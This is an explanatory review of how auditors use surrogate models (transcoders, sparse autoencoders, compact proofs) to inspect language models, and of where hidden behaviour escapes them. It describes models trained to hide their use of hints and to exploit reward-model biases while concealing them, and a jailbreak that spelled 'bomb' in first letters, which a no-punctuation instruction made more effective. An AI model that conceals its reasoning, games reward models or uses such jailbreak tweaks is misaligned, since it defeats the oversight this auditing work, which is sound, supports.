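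A frontier transformer belongs to none of these classes. It has no small set of leaves to compare, and its attention layers combine inputs in ways that a sum of separate curves cannot represent. Listing every input is also infeasible, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. Methods for verifying neural networks exist, but Wei and colleagues point out that they check a single network, usually only in a small neighbourhood of a given input.

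In the surrogate argument that Wei and colleagues consider, the gap between a complex model and a safe reference is at most the sum of two gaps, the first between the model and a simple approximation of it, and the second between the approximation and the reference. The second gap may be easy to compute, but the first requires a limit on the approximation's error over all inputs. They knew of no explanation method that provides such a limit, and they note that finding one might be no easier than solving the original problem. They suggest training the approximation to limit large errors instead of the average error, though it is unclear what guarantee this would give.

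Verification has since made some progress on comparing two networks. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, compare a network with one of its own circuits. They join the two into a single network that takes one input and produces both outputs, then use an existing verifier to check that the outputs differ by at most a chosen tolerance δ for every input within a small distance of selected inputs. In another version, they fix the input and let the parts outside the circuit take any values they could produce for a range of inputs. This is a strict form of the ablation tests for circuits because it covers a continuous range of values instead of a sample.

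In experiments by Hadad and colleagues, tiny changes to the input broke circuits that standard sampling methods had found. They tested only image networks of the kind common in verification research. A small change to an image produces another image, but changing one word of a prompt is a large jump, so a guarantee that holds only for small changes would cover very few other prompts. Unlike a circuit, a bridged sparse model is also a separate network, not part of its target.

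### Proofs about the target itself

An auditor could avoid the transfer problem by using her understanding of a model to prove something about the model itself. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried this with very small transformers in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 models to output the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of lists.

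Anyone can prove a model's accuracy by running it on all 16.8 million possible lists. The researchers wanted a proof that takes fewer calculations to check, so they first worked out how the models choose the largest number. A single attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next smaller one, and copies what it attends to. The order of the numbers has little effect.

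The head outputs a weighted average of what it copies. The researchers used this to prove that a model is right about a list if it is right about certain simpler lists made from the same numbers. Each simpler list has the same maximum and the same last number, and at most one other number, which may be repeated. To prove that the model handles (5, 9, 30, 12), for example, they check lists such as (5, 5, 30, 12) and (9, 9, 30, 12). The same few simple lists cover many other lists, so there are fewer to check.

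The proofs become even shorter when they use the rest of the explanation, including the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size. The explanation never fits the model perfectly, so the proofs assume that whatever it leaves out takes the values that would harm accuracy most.

| Proof | Calculations (approximate) | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every list | 141 trillion | 99.92% |
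| Check only the simpler lists | 34 million | 95.31% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of combining worst cases | 2 million | 34.9% |

Understanding the models reduced the work by a factor of about four million in the second proof and 67 million in the third, but the results were weaker, even though the models had not changed. The third proof allows for errors on almost 30% of lists, while the models actually make errors on fewer than one in 1,000.

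The last two rows differ because one method combines worst cases that can't happen together. If two parts of the model depend on the same number, a researcher who finds the worst value for each part separately may assume the number is 7 in one part and 50 in the other. The better method moves most of the shared dependence into one part before finding the worst values.

Small unexplained errors can also compound. The matrix that determines attention has one component about 620 times as strong as the next, so Gross and colleagues could replace the matrix with this component and introduce little error. When they approximated each of the matrices multiplied to form it in the same way, the individual errors were small, but the worst-case combined error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the resulting guarantee was worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation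 for why such errors cancel out in practice.

Unlike an argument from a surrogate, a compact proof gives a valid lower limit for any model of the same type, so a mistaken explanation can make the result weak but not false. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes compact proofs as a way to test explanations, since a better explanation should give a tighter limit or a shorter proof. In the experiments, models that fitted the simplified account of attention more closely had tighter limits.

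A proof also needs a precise definition of good performance and a known distribution of inputs. It is easier to define "outputs the largest number" than "does not pursue a hidden goal". A proof of 95.31% average accuracy would also not rule out a fault on a few chosen inputs.

### What the unexplained part costs in a language model

Each of these proofs required people to analyse a model by hand. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate one automatically from a crosscoder, a set of features that reconstructs a model's activations at many layers at once. Suppose the reconstruction at layer l − 1 is within ε_(l−1) of the true activations, and that layer l can magnify any difference in its input by a factor of at most K. Then

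ε_l ≤ K · ε_(l−1) + t_l

The first term is the old error after layer l has magnified it. The second, t_l, is the new error, found by running layer l on the reconstruction and comparing the result with the reconstruction at the next layer. If K is 2 and every layer adds an error of 0.01, the limit on the error is about 10 after ten layers and more than 10,000 after twenty. The actual error may be tiny, but the limit must hold even if every layer magnifies the error as much as possible.

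The researchers tried the method on a small model that writes children's stories. It gives a useful limit for a single MLP layer, but they do not expect it to give one for the whole model. Much of the new error in such a layer comes from interactions between features. The simplest version of the proof treats each neuron as if only its strongest feature mattered and counts the input from all other features as error. The strongest feature accounted for only 30% of the total feature input to an average neuron.

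An auditor could therefore train the surrogate to be easier to use in a proof as well as easier to read. Penalising interactions during training raised the strongest feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. With a moderate penalty, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron of one layer preserved 63% of the performance that all the features recovered, compared with 10% without the penalty. The method doesn't yet fully cover attention or normalisation, and a proof about a language model would need to cover both.

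### A licence for a surrogate

Engineers and scientists face a similar problem when they use a model's predictions in place of experiments. *When May a Model Replace the Experiment?* (Ma and Zhao, August 2026) proposes rules for when this is safe. In the paper's setting, a surrogate predicts the quality of many candidates, such as materials or neural network designs, and the search picks the one with the highest prediction, called the "champion". The true quality comes from an oracle, which is an expensive experiment or full evaluation.

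High average accuracy does not guarantee that the candidate a surrogate scores highest is a good one. Suppose half of 10,000 candidates have a quality of 1 and the rest have a quality of 0. A surrogate predicts all of them perfectly except for one candidate of quality 0, for which it predicts 1.1. Its predictions explain 99.95% of the variation in quality, but it scores that worthless candidate highest.

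A search tends to find the surrogate's mistakes because overrated candidates rise to the top. If the surrogate overrates a share p of candidates, the chance that the champion among N is overrated can be as high as

1 − (1 − p)^N

If a surrogate is wrong on 1% of inputs and its errors are independent, the chance that it is wrong on at least one of 100 inputs is 63%. A developer would run this risk if she used a surrogate to choose the safest of 100 system prompts for a language model. The surrogate would be right about almost all prompts in a random sample, but it could well be wrong about the one she picks.

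The chance can also be much lower, because overrated candidates may not reach the top. Ma and Zhao trained two simple surrogates with the same recipe, and each overrated about 25% of candidates in random tests. When the surrogates were used to choose from 1,000 candidates, one never picked an overrated candidate and the other always did.

Ma and Zhao therefore recommend auditing the candidates that the search selects. In each round, the auditor draws a fresh pool of candidates, picks the one the surrogate rates highest, and checks only that one against the oracle. About 300 rounds without a failure show, at 95% confidence, that the surrogate overrates its top candidate at most 1% of the time. For pools of 100, a random sample would need about 30,000 evaluations to give the same guarantee, because it would have to show that the surrogate overrates at most one candidate in 10,000.

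This smaller audit shows whether the champion is as good as predicted, but not whether the surrogate missed a much better candidate. Ma and Zhao prove that any audit able to detect such a miss needs, in the worst case, a number of evaluations that grows in proportion to the size of the pool. For an auditor searching for dangerous prompts, the missed candidate could be the most dangerous one.

A surrogate that passes receives a "licence" for one trained model, one source of candidates and one pool size. Retraining the surrogate cancels the licence. If the distribution of candidates shifts by β (the largest change in the probability of any set of candidates), the permitted failure rate rises by as much as N × β, where N is the pool size. For pools of 100, a shift of 0.2% could add 20 percentage points. Unlike the rule based on R, this rule gives a finite limit even for kinds of candidates that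 were absent before, but even a small shift makes it useless for large pools.

In practice, the licences held under larger shifts than this limit suggests. In one experiment with pools of 100, the limit was useless at a shift of 3%, but failures did not exceed the permitted rate until the shift reached about 20%. Nobody can observe the size of a shift directly in a real search, so Ma and Zhao recommend a new audit whenever anything changes. In a test where the true objective changed, all 24 renewed licences held, and each renewal took 120 evaluations, the same as the original audit.

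The surrogate's own predictions cannot justify continuing to rely on it in place of the original. Ma and Zhao give an example with two candidates, in which a search counts the surrogate's predictions as measurements. Each time the surrogate repeats a wrong prediction, the search's confidence rises, until it certifies the worse candidate without any experiments. An AI auditor could make a similar mistake by using one model as both the surrogate and the judge of whether the target's replies are acceptable.

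The comparison between materials design and auditing has limits. An experiment can measure a material's quality, but running the target model only produces a reply, which may not show whether the model has a hidden goal. Running a language model also takes less work than making a new material, so a surrogate saves less, unless judging the replies takes a lot of work.

A more basic difference is that a designer usually needs only one good candidate. In Ma and Zhao's tests, licensed surrogates reduced the work of finding one by a factor of 14, including training and auditing, in a search that produced 100 certified designs. But certifying the best candidate on a fixed list requires evaluating each one, however good the surrogate, if the quality of one reveals nothing about the others. Similarly, an auditor may need only one example of misbehaviour, but showing that no prompt causes misbehaviour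 requires evaluating every prompt, unless a shared mechanism links the results.

Ma and Zhao tested their rules on settings for two small prediction models and on 15,625 designs for image-recognition networks, not on language models. Their guarantees also assume that candidates in use come from the same source as those in the audit, so they don't cover an attacker who searches differently. The re-auditing rule applies more easily, because a developer who updates the target changes the oracle.

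## Where dangerous behaviour can escape the surrogate

A surrogate can agree with its target on nearly every prompt an auditor tries and still miss the dangerous behaviour she is looking for. That behaviour could depend on inputs unlike the surrogate's training data, on activations the surrogate fails to reproduce, on parts of the target that the surrogate doesn't replace, or on skills the surrogate lacks. A developer could also introduce it by changing the target after the auditor has studied the surrogate. Sometimes she can detect that the two models differ without knowing why, and she can then treat the difference as a warning.

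### Unfamiliar inputs

A surrogate is trained to match its target only on the training data. If the target misbehaves only when a prompt contains a certain rare phrase, and that phrase never occurs in the data, nothing in training teaches the surrogate that behaviour.

Friedman and colleagues gave an early demonstration of the problem in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023). They trained small transformers on sequences of nested brackets, in which each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. They then simplified the queries and keys that an attention head compares, for example by compressing them to a few dimensions. With four dimensions, the simplified model agreed with the original almost 100% of the time on sequences with nesting patterns seen in training, but it was less faithful on new patterns. They also found a gap in faithfulness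 between familiar and unfamiliar inputs in models that complete program code.

One simplified model, in which each position attended only to its best match, handled some new inputs better than the original did, so an auditor who relied on it would have overestimated the original. An attention head in the original weights each position by the exponential of its match score. If the right position scores 4 points higher than each of 10 others, it receives 1/(1 + 10e⁻⁴), or about 85% of the attention. With 100 others, it receives only 35%. The simplified head gives it 100% in both cases, so it could keep working on long inputs after the original had begun to fail.

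These models were small, and the simplifications of them were cruder than a transcoder. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026) ran a later test with sparse autoencoders in *At the Edge of Understanding*. They trained a small version of GPT-2 on children's stories without spelling mistakes, trained autoencoders on its activations, and then added typos to new stories. The number of active features rose almost in proportion to the share of misspelt words, reaching nearly 30% above normal when every word contained a typo. They call the extra features spurious, and an auditor who took them to describe the story's content would be misled.

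Typos also change the target's behaviour. When 5% of the words in exam questions contained a typo, accuracy fell from 66.7% to 51.0% for the open model Llama 3.1 8B and from 91.3% to 86.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5-thinking-nano. An auditor therefore can't assume that only the surrogate fails on unusual inputs.

An auditor can add misspelt text, other languages and known jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training) to the surrogate's training data. This helps with the kinds of input she can anticipate. A local replacement model also gives her some warning about inputs she did not anticipate, because the error terms are large where the transcoders perform poorly. Ameisen and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a request for malware in scrambled spelling and capitals, which the model refused. Almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers could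 not trace where the refusal came from, but they could see that the method had failed. A student model gives no such warning, because it answers every prompt without showing whether the target would give the same answer.

### What the features leave out

Error terms also matter on ordinary prompts. In a representative graph for Anthropic's 18-layer model, 61% of the influence on the output passed only through features with a cross-layer transcoder, and 37% with ordinary transcoders. The rest started at error terms, and any mechanism that the features don't capture would be in that remainder.

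If the error were random noise, an auditor could reasonably ignore it. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that it has a good deal of structure. They studied autoencoders for three open models with two to nine billion parameters. For an activation x, the error is

e(x) = x − SAE(x)

where SAE(x) is the autoencoder's reconstruction. They looked for the matrix B that makes Bx the best prediction of e(x), and tested it on activations they had not used to find it. It typically explained about half of the variation in the error, though the figure ranged from 15% to 72% between autoencoders. Another simple linear formula predicted the size of the error even better, explaining 70% to 95% of its variation. Large autoencoders also struggled with mostly the same tokens as small ones. An autoencoder therefore fails repeatedly in the same directions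 and on the same text.

The "nonlinear" error, e(x) − Bx, is what remains after subtracting the prediction. In the middle layers the researchers examined most closely, its size stayed about the same in larger autoencoders with a similar number of active features per token. If this trend continues, enlarging the autoencoder will never remove the nonlinear error. The researchers suspect that it contains fewer undiscovered features than the rest of the error. When they trained a new autoencoder on each part, the one for the nonlinear part left 59% of the variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the other, and its features were slightly harder to interpret. These differences are small, so they are weak evidence that the two parts are fundamentally different.

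The target model uses the information in both parts of the error. Replacing a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction made the model worse at predicting text, and adding back one part of the error at a time restored performance roughly in proportion to that part's size. This result is an average over ordinary text, so it doesn't show what the model uses the information for, and it is not evidence that the error hides anything dangerous. But an auditor can't dismiss the error as irrelevant to the model's behaviour.

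The size of a reconstruction error alone is a poor guide to its effect on the model's predictions. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (2024) examined autoencoders trained to preserve the model's output, which tend to have large reconstruction errors but change the predictions little. When the researchers scaled up these errors, the KL divergence stayed low at first and then rose steeply. An error with little effect on ordinary text could therefore have a large effect on a prompt that makes it somewhat larger.

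Engels and colleagues tried to reduce the error in two ways. A slower search for the best features for each token cut the unexplained variance by 3% to 5%, but left almost all of the nonlinear part of the error. Reconstructions from earlier parts of the network explained more of the nonlinear part, and predicted up to about 10% of the total error. In an attribution graph, this could give some error terms the incoming edges they now lack, so an auditor could trace a little further back. Large and small autoencoders fail on the same text, so the auditor could also use a small one to list the prompts with the largest errors, then study the target directly on those.

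### Attention and other frozen parts

A local replacement model copies its attention patterns from the target, so a behaviour that depends on where the target attends can appear in the surrogate without an explanation. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally", but does not show that the model attended to it because the word before it was also "Aunt".

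The same omission could hide a model's loyalty to a government. The model might read ten reports about the government while its attention heads pass over the three that criticise it. The graph would show favourable facts leading to a favourable answer, and every step would look reasonable. To detect the loyalty, the auditor would have to notice which facts were missing from the graph.

Attention is not beyond analysis. The score that determines how much position q takes from position k is

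score = (W_Q x_q) · (W_K x_k)

where x_q and x_k are the activations at the two positions and W_Q and W_K are weight matrices. If each activation is a sum of features, the score is a sum over pairs, with one feature from each position. In the Aunt Sally example, one such pair might join "the current word is Aunt" to "the previous word was Aunt". Ameisen and colleagues point out that the number of pairs grows quickly. With about 100 active features at each position, one attention head has 10,000 pairs to consider for every two positions. They also suspect that heads share work, so the pairs for a single head may be misleading.

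The error term makes this even harder, because if features supply 80% of what the head reads at each position, pairs of features supply only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the score. The remaining 36% involves an error term on at least one side.

Anthropic's researchers had some success by hand. In the question about the end of the Second World War, they found three features that respond to the correct option, and experiments on the model confirmed that these features were crucial. In a later update on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, they introduced a general method for decomposing attention, to fill what they called a major gap. Weight-sparse models don't have this gap, because their attention layers are sparse too. The string-closing circuit, for example, includes the key and the query that make the head attend to the opening quotation mark.

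An auditor can test whether attention is responsible for behaviour that comes from later training. For comparison, Hu and colleagues used a hybrid that combined the reasoning model's attention layers with the base model's MLP layers. It showed little sign of reasoning, and its answers were about as long and accurate as the base model's. Changes to attention were therefore not enough to produce the behaviour, although they might still be necessary for it. If a similar hybrid kept the suspicious behaviour, the auditor would know that transcoders were the wrong tool for finding it.

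Attribution graphs also leave out inactive features by default, though these can matter as much as active ones. Claude 3.5 Haiku has "can't answer" features that other features switch off when a question names someone the model knows. To explain why the model makes up facts about a person, a researcher has to ask why the "can't answer" features are inactive. Comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin" revealed these features. An auditor who wanted to know why a model failed to refuse a request would need a similar comparison with a request that it does refuse.

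The surrogate can also respond differently from the target when activations are changed, and Ameisen and colleagues suspect that frozen normalisation is part of the cause. When they made the same changes in the target and the local replacement model, the effects one layer later were similar (cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the differences grew considerably over the following layers, especially in the size of the effects.

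### Skills the surrogate lacks

A surrogate may be harmless because it is weak. An auditor who wants to know whether a target can write working malware can't find out from a surrogate that can't write working programs, even if she traces every one of its circuits correctly.

A small gap in accuracy can become a large gap in ability when a task has many steps. If the target gets each of 50 independent steps right 99% of the time, it completes the task in 61% of attempts. A surrogate that gets each step right 95% of the time completes it in only 8%. The two models would look similar in a test of single steps, and an auditor might conclude from the surrogate's full attempts that the danger was small.

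Mao and colleagues provide some evidence that a smaller model can lack a mechanism found in a larger one. They looked for memory circuits in four Qwen-3 models, with 0.6, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters. The smallest lacked circuits for extracting facts from a conversation, although its transcoders scored at least as well on fidelity as those for the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. If these scores can be trusted, despite the weaknesses discussed earlier, a researcher could explain a small model accurately and still miss a mechanism that a larger model of the same family uses. None of the four models was trained as a surrogate for another, so the result illustrates the danger but does not measure how often it occurs in surrogates.

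Replacement models have an advantage because they keep much of the target. Hu and colleagues' adapters were still less accurate than the target, but retraining the MLP layers directly left about the same gap. The researchers therefore attribute the gap mainly to their training data, which suggests that better data could recover more of the skill without making the surrogate less readable. Weight-sparse models are more limited because matching a capable target takes much more computation.

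An auditor can guard against this problem by comparing the surrogate's skills with the target's before she inspects the surrogate. If the target solves 70% of a set of programming problems and the surrogate solves 5%, she should not use the surrogate to judge what the target can program. She might still use it to study inclinations, because a weak model that clumsily tries to mislead people could reveal a tendency that the target shares.

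Some inclinations depend on skill. A target that lies only when a check is unlikely must be able to estimate whether someone will check. If the surrogate can't make that estimate, it can't reproduce the pattern and may seem consistently honest or consistently dishonest. Tests should therefore cover the skills that the suspected behaviour would need, as well as those that would make it harmful.

### Changes after the surrogate is built

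Most surrogates describe a target at one moment. A developer may then fine-tune the target (train it further on a narrower set of data) or quantise it (store its weights with fewer digits so that it runs faster), and both change the network itself. The developer may also connect it to tools or let it work for hours on its own. These uses don't change the network, but they fill its input with web pages, error messages and its own earlier text, which may look nothing like the surrogate's training data. *Gemma Scope* reports that autoencoders reconstruct the early tokens of a text more easily than later ones, so tests on short passages can make an autoencoder look better than it would be in a long run.

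Much of the evidence on such changes concerns fine-tuning, and some of it is reassuring. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports a test of autoencoders trained on a base model and used on the version trained to follow instructions. They harmed the model's text prediction only slightly more than autoencoders trained on the instruction-following version did. *DLM-Scope* (2026) reports a similar result for Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked words instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders for the base model worked almost as well on the instruction-following version at five of the six depths tested, and noticeably worse at the deepest.

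*Gemma Scope* suggests as an explanation that fine-tuning may mostly change how strongly the model uses features it already has, and add a few new features that have little effect on predicting the next token. That would make old surrogates easy to reuse, but it is a concern for auditors because a rare dangerous behaviour might involve a new feature that has little effect on ordinary predictions.

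In *Believe it or Not*, a 2026 ICML workshop study, Singhal and Kumar tested an old surrogate on a model that had learned to hide its use of hints. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, on multiple-choice questions that contained hints about the answer. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same question and makes the better ones more likely. The model learned to use the hints and to write plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with hints and 38% without, so its written reasoning did not show how it reached most of its correct answers.

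The researchers then took cross-layer transcoders that had been trained on the original model and ran them on the fine-tuned one. The transcoders came from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), an open set of interpretability tools for the whole Gemma 3 family. The researchers inferred that fine-tuning had added new computation where the transcoders reproduced the fine-tuned model's activations less well than the original's.

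The mismatch was concentrated in layers 20 to 23. Two features in earlier layers were also active on every prompt tested, although they had never been active in the original model. The old transcoders therefore showed that the model had changed and roughly where, but their mismatch did not distinguish the use of hints from harmless changes in answer formatting. The part of the mismatch specific to hints was about a tenth of the total change.

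Singhal and Kumar also found that the pattern of mismatch with correct hints correlated at 0.971 with the pattern for wrong hints. They take this to prove a stronger claim, that the model had learned a general mechanism for concealment, whatever the hint said. A new answer format could be a simpler explanation. If the format causes most of the mismatch and is the same in both conditions, the two patterns will be similar whether or not the model has such a mechanism.

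An auditor who knows a model has been fine-tuned can build a surrogate for only what changed, as Hu and colleagues did. This avoids explaining the whole network again, but it does not immediately identify the dangerous part. Their model had been fine-tuned for reasoning, but when a language model sorted a sample of the adapter features, only 8.6% seemed directly related to reasoning. About 48% looked like general language features, and 37% responded to technical content in mathematics, science or code.

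### Mismatch as an alarm

Singhal and Kumar's experiment suggests that a surrogate that no longer fits its target still has a modest use, because an auditor can monitor the mismatch and investigate when it grows. She doesn't have to understand the surrogate's features, so it matters less that two transcoders for the same layer can learn mostly different ones. She does need the target's activations, and usually those of an earlier version for comparison.

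One kind of alarm applies to the whole model and indicates that it has changed since the surrogate was built. It works best when the developer claims to have changed nothing, because any clear rise in mismatch between the surrogate and the model on the same prompts contradicts that claim. It is much less informative after an announced update, because ordinary training can also cause a large mismatch.

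In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), an autoencoder trained on the base version of Qwen3-1.7B explained only 50% of the variance in the instruction-following version's activations on questions that the model had refused or answered wrongly. An earlier check had given 82%, but it used activations from a layer the autoencoder was not made for. An auditor who measures at the wrong layer could therefore raise a false alarm or miss a real problem. The autoencoder's features were useful despite the poor fit, since changing them flipped the model's response in all 30 cases tested.

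The mismatch can also be small after training that an auditor should examine. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) studies models that take in images and text, and whose written reasoning can hide what drives their answers. Autoencoders trained before fine-tuning still fitted well after 200 fine-tuning steps. The cosine similarity between real and reconstructed activations fell from 0.987 to 0.971 in one experiment and from 0.984 to 0.968 in another. The first change looks larger when measured as the share of a vector that the reconstruction misses. That share is about one minus the square of the similarity, and it rose from roughly 2.6% to 5.7%. Whether an auditor should worry about this rise depends on how much harmless training would have increased the same share.

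An auditor can estimate how much mismatch ordinary fine-tuning causes by asking the developer for several versions fine-tuned in ordinary ways and measuring the mismatch in each. If the mismatch in harmless versions is normally distributed with a mean of 10 units and a standard deviation of 2, an alarm set at 14 would go off for about 2% of them. If a hidden behaviour added one unit, the alarm would go off only about 7% of the time. If it added ten units, the alarm would almost always go off.

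An auditor can detect a weaker signal by giving the fine-tuned model the same questions with and without hints and comparing the results, because most of the mismatch from its new answer format cancels out. But she has to suspect that hints matter before she can choose those questions. She should also watch which features are active, as Singhal and Kumar did, because the reconstruction error may barely change when a model uses existing features in a new way.

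Another kind of alarm applies to single prompts. For each token, Suresh and colleagues combine the reconstruction error with the activity of unusual features into an "energy score":

F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖²/s + Σᵢ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

Here x̂ is the autoencoder's reconstruction, s is its median squared error on the training data, zᵢ is the activation of feature i, and pᵢ is how often that feature is active in the training data. A feature active half the time adds nothing, while one active once in 1,000 cases adds about 6.9 for each unit of activation. The score is therefore high if the autoencoder reconstructs the input badly or needs rare features to reconstruct it.

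Suresh and colleagues report that autoencoders flagged successful jailbreaks as unusual. A developer could score how unusual a prompt is while the model is still reading it, and stop the model before it replies if the score is high. This would cover prompts nobody had thought of during the audit, provided they produced unusual activations inside the model. It would miss a trigger made of ordinary words if the model handled it with common features and a normal reconstruction error.

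The alarm would also go off for many harmless prompts. If 0.1% of harmless prompts exceed the threshold, a product that answers a billion queries will produce about a million false alarms. If one query in a million is dangerous and the alarm catches all of them, only about one alarm in 1,000 is real. Typos, rare languages and odd formatting would cause many of the false alarms.

EleutherAI, a research group, studies a version of this problem called mechanistic anomaly detection. In its experiments, names in the prompt belong to one of two groups, "Alice names" and "Bob names", and a detector learns from trusted examples what the model's normal processing looks like. Adding more names made the problem harder. In the "online" version, the detector must judge each new prompt without having seen other untrusted ones. In the "offline" version, it can compare a whole collection of new prompts with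 the trusted ones, but without labels showing which are anomalous. The offline version suits an auditor better than a developer who must block prompts as they arrive. An auditor can rank a month of logged prompts by how unusual the model's processing was, then check the target's replies to the highest-ranked ones.

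## Checking a surrogate's findings on the deployed model

An auditor who finds a suspicious mechanism in a surrogate can often test for it in the target. She can use the mechanism to work out which prompt to send or which activation to change, and what should happen if the target works the same way. She has no comparable test if she finds nothing suspicious. If she finds no circuit for a secret loyalty in the surrogate, for example, she can predict only that the target will behave normally on every possible prompt, and each normal reply adds very little support for that prediction.

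Tests on the target can confirm a surrogate's finding more firmly than they can refute it. If a prompt triggers a biased circuit in the surrogate but the target answers it fairly, the target may lack the circuit, or it may have a similar one that responds to different wording.

### A prediction from a bracket-counting circuit

Gao and colleagues made a successful prediction of this kind from a weight-sparse model. The model had to close a Python list with one square bracket if the list was flat and two if it was nested inside another list. They traced how it chose:

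1. Each opening bracket activates "bracket detector" channels.
2. An attention head averages the detector over all the tokens so far. It can do this because its queries are close to zero, so it attends to every position about equally. The model treats this average as the depth of nesting.
3. A later attention head compares the average with a threshold and promotes the double bracket if the average is high enough.

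The weakness of this method is that an average depends on the length of the text as well as the number of brackets. To see the effect, suppose the detector is 1 at an opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Circuit's choice | Correct choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | One | One |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | Two | Two |
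| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | One | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | Two | One |

The researchers predicted both errors and then produced them. Stray opening brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with two brackets, and a long nested list made it close with only one. The second error, which they call "context dilution", also occurred in the full sparse model, so pruning had not created it. Dense models of similar ability also failed when the researchers tested them on long lists.

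The dense models were trained separately from the sparse one, with no bridges between them, and the finding still carried over. Their own outputs show that they have the weakness. The cause is less certain, because a model could lose track of brackets in a long list for other reasons. A more specific test would add stray opening brackets before a long nested list. If a dense model also relies on an average, the extra brackets should make it more likely to answer correctly, which few other explanations would predict.

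### Changing features inside the target

Anthropic's researchers test attribution graphs by changing the target's activations, as Gao and colleagues did when they steered a dense model through a bridge. The procedure that Ameisen and colleagues describe has three steps:

1. They choose a group of features that seem to play the same role, such as all those related to Texas.
2. They multiply the activations of these features by a chosen factor, often −1, and calculate how this changes the MLP outputs over a range of layers.
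3. They run the target with the changed outputs held in place over that range, and measure the effect on later features and on the predicted token. They keep the attention patterns from the unchanged run.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used this procedure on Claude 3.5 Haiku. They labelled and grouped the features before measuring any effects. In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that it first identified Texas and then Austin. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the researchers replaced the "Texas" features with "California" ones, it answered "Sacramento".

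Across 20 prompts, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the target. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs predicted fairly well which effects would be large. In rhyming poems, Claude 3.5 Haiku often seemed to choose the last word of a line before writing the line. To test this, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the planning stage in 25 randomly chosen poems, and the line ended with the corresponding word in 70% of cases. However, they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated.

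The predictions were less reliable on details. When the model added 36 and 59, suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98. The model seemed to have added 9 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91.

### How much a successful test proves

Some of these successes were almost guaranteed. Suppose a graph shows that feature A activates feature B, which activates feature C, which makes a certain word more likely. With attention frozen, the direct effect of A on B depends on fixed weights, so the experiment is almost certain to match the graph on that effect. We learn more from whether C and the word's probability also change. Lindsey and colleagues therefore regard effects on the model's output as the most important evidence.

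Ameisen and colleagues also made choices that could favour a positive result. They typically tried several ranges of layers and used the one with the largest effect. They often had to push features well below zero, or far above their usual activation, before the output changed. They suspect such large changes were needed because each experiment captures only part of a mechanism, but extreme changes may also produce effects that never occur in normal use.

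Freezing attention can even reverse the result. Lindsey and colleagues studied a jailbreak that hid the word "bomb" in the first letters of other words. Claude 3.5 Haiku began to comply, then refused at the start of its next sentence. The graph suggested that features for the start of a sentence helped trigger the refusal. When the researchers switched these features off with attention frozen, the model refused more directly. When they let attention respond to the change, as it would in the deployed model, the model kept complying. An auditor who ran only the frozen version would have misjudged what those features do.

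The same case led to a test that needed no access to the model's internals. If the refusal depended on starting a new sentence, asking the model to write without punctuation should delay it. When the researchers added this instruction, the jailbreak became somewhat more effective. This is a weaker test of the mechanism than editing features, because the instruction also changes the prompt in other ways, but it reveals a weakness that matters in practice.

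### A model with a hidden goal

Lindsey and colleagues also studied a model with a hidden goal. Marks and colleagues had trained it for auditing research, using fictional documents about the biases of reward models, the networks that score a language model's replies during training. According to the documents, for example, reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these biases and penalised it for mentioning them. The model also began to exploit biases in the documents that it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from reward models.

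Anthropic's team trained a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features on this model. One feature responded to descriptions of the biases. It was active in all 100 short conversations they tried, whatever the subject, but in only one of 100 when they gave the model the same text without the conversation format. Five other features showed a similar pattern, though one was active in only 19% of the conversations.

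The team then suppressed the bias features in the target:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Adding a verse about the poem it has just written | About 48% | About 12% |
| Advising the user to call the emergency services after a question about law schools | 42% | 6% |
| Advising the same user to vote | 56% | 0% |

The figures for the law-school question come from 50 replies after a chosen point in the answer. When the model recommended chocolate for a soup in another example, most of the influence on its answer bypassed the bias features. The researchers suggest that training had also taught the model a direct habit of recommending chocolate. Suppressing the bias features still changed the answer to "vegetables", but a developer who removed only the features for a hidden goal might leave such habits in place.

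This is the closest published example to the hidden loyalty problem. The surrogate contained a sign of the goal, and changing the corresponding activations in the target changed the target's behaviour. But the researchers knew what the goal was and where it came from. They also trained the transcoder on text that included the fictional documents, which made it more likely to learn a feature for the biases. An auditor of an unfamiliar model would not know which documents to include.

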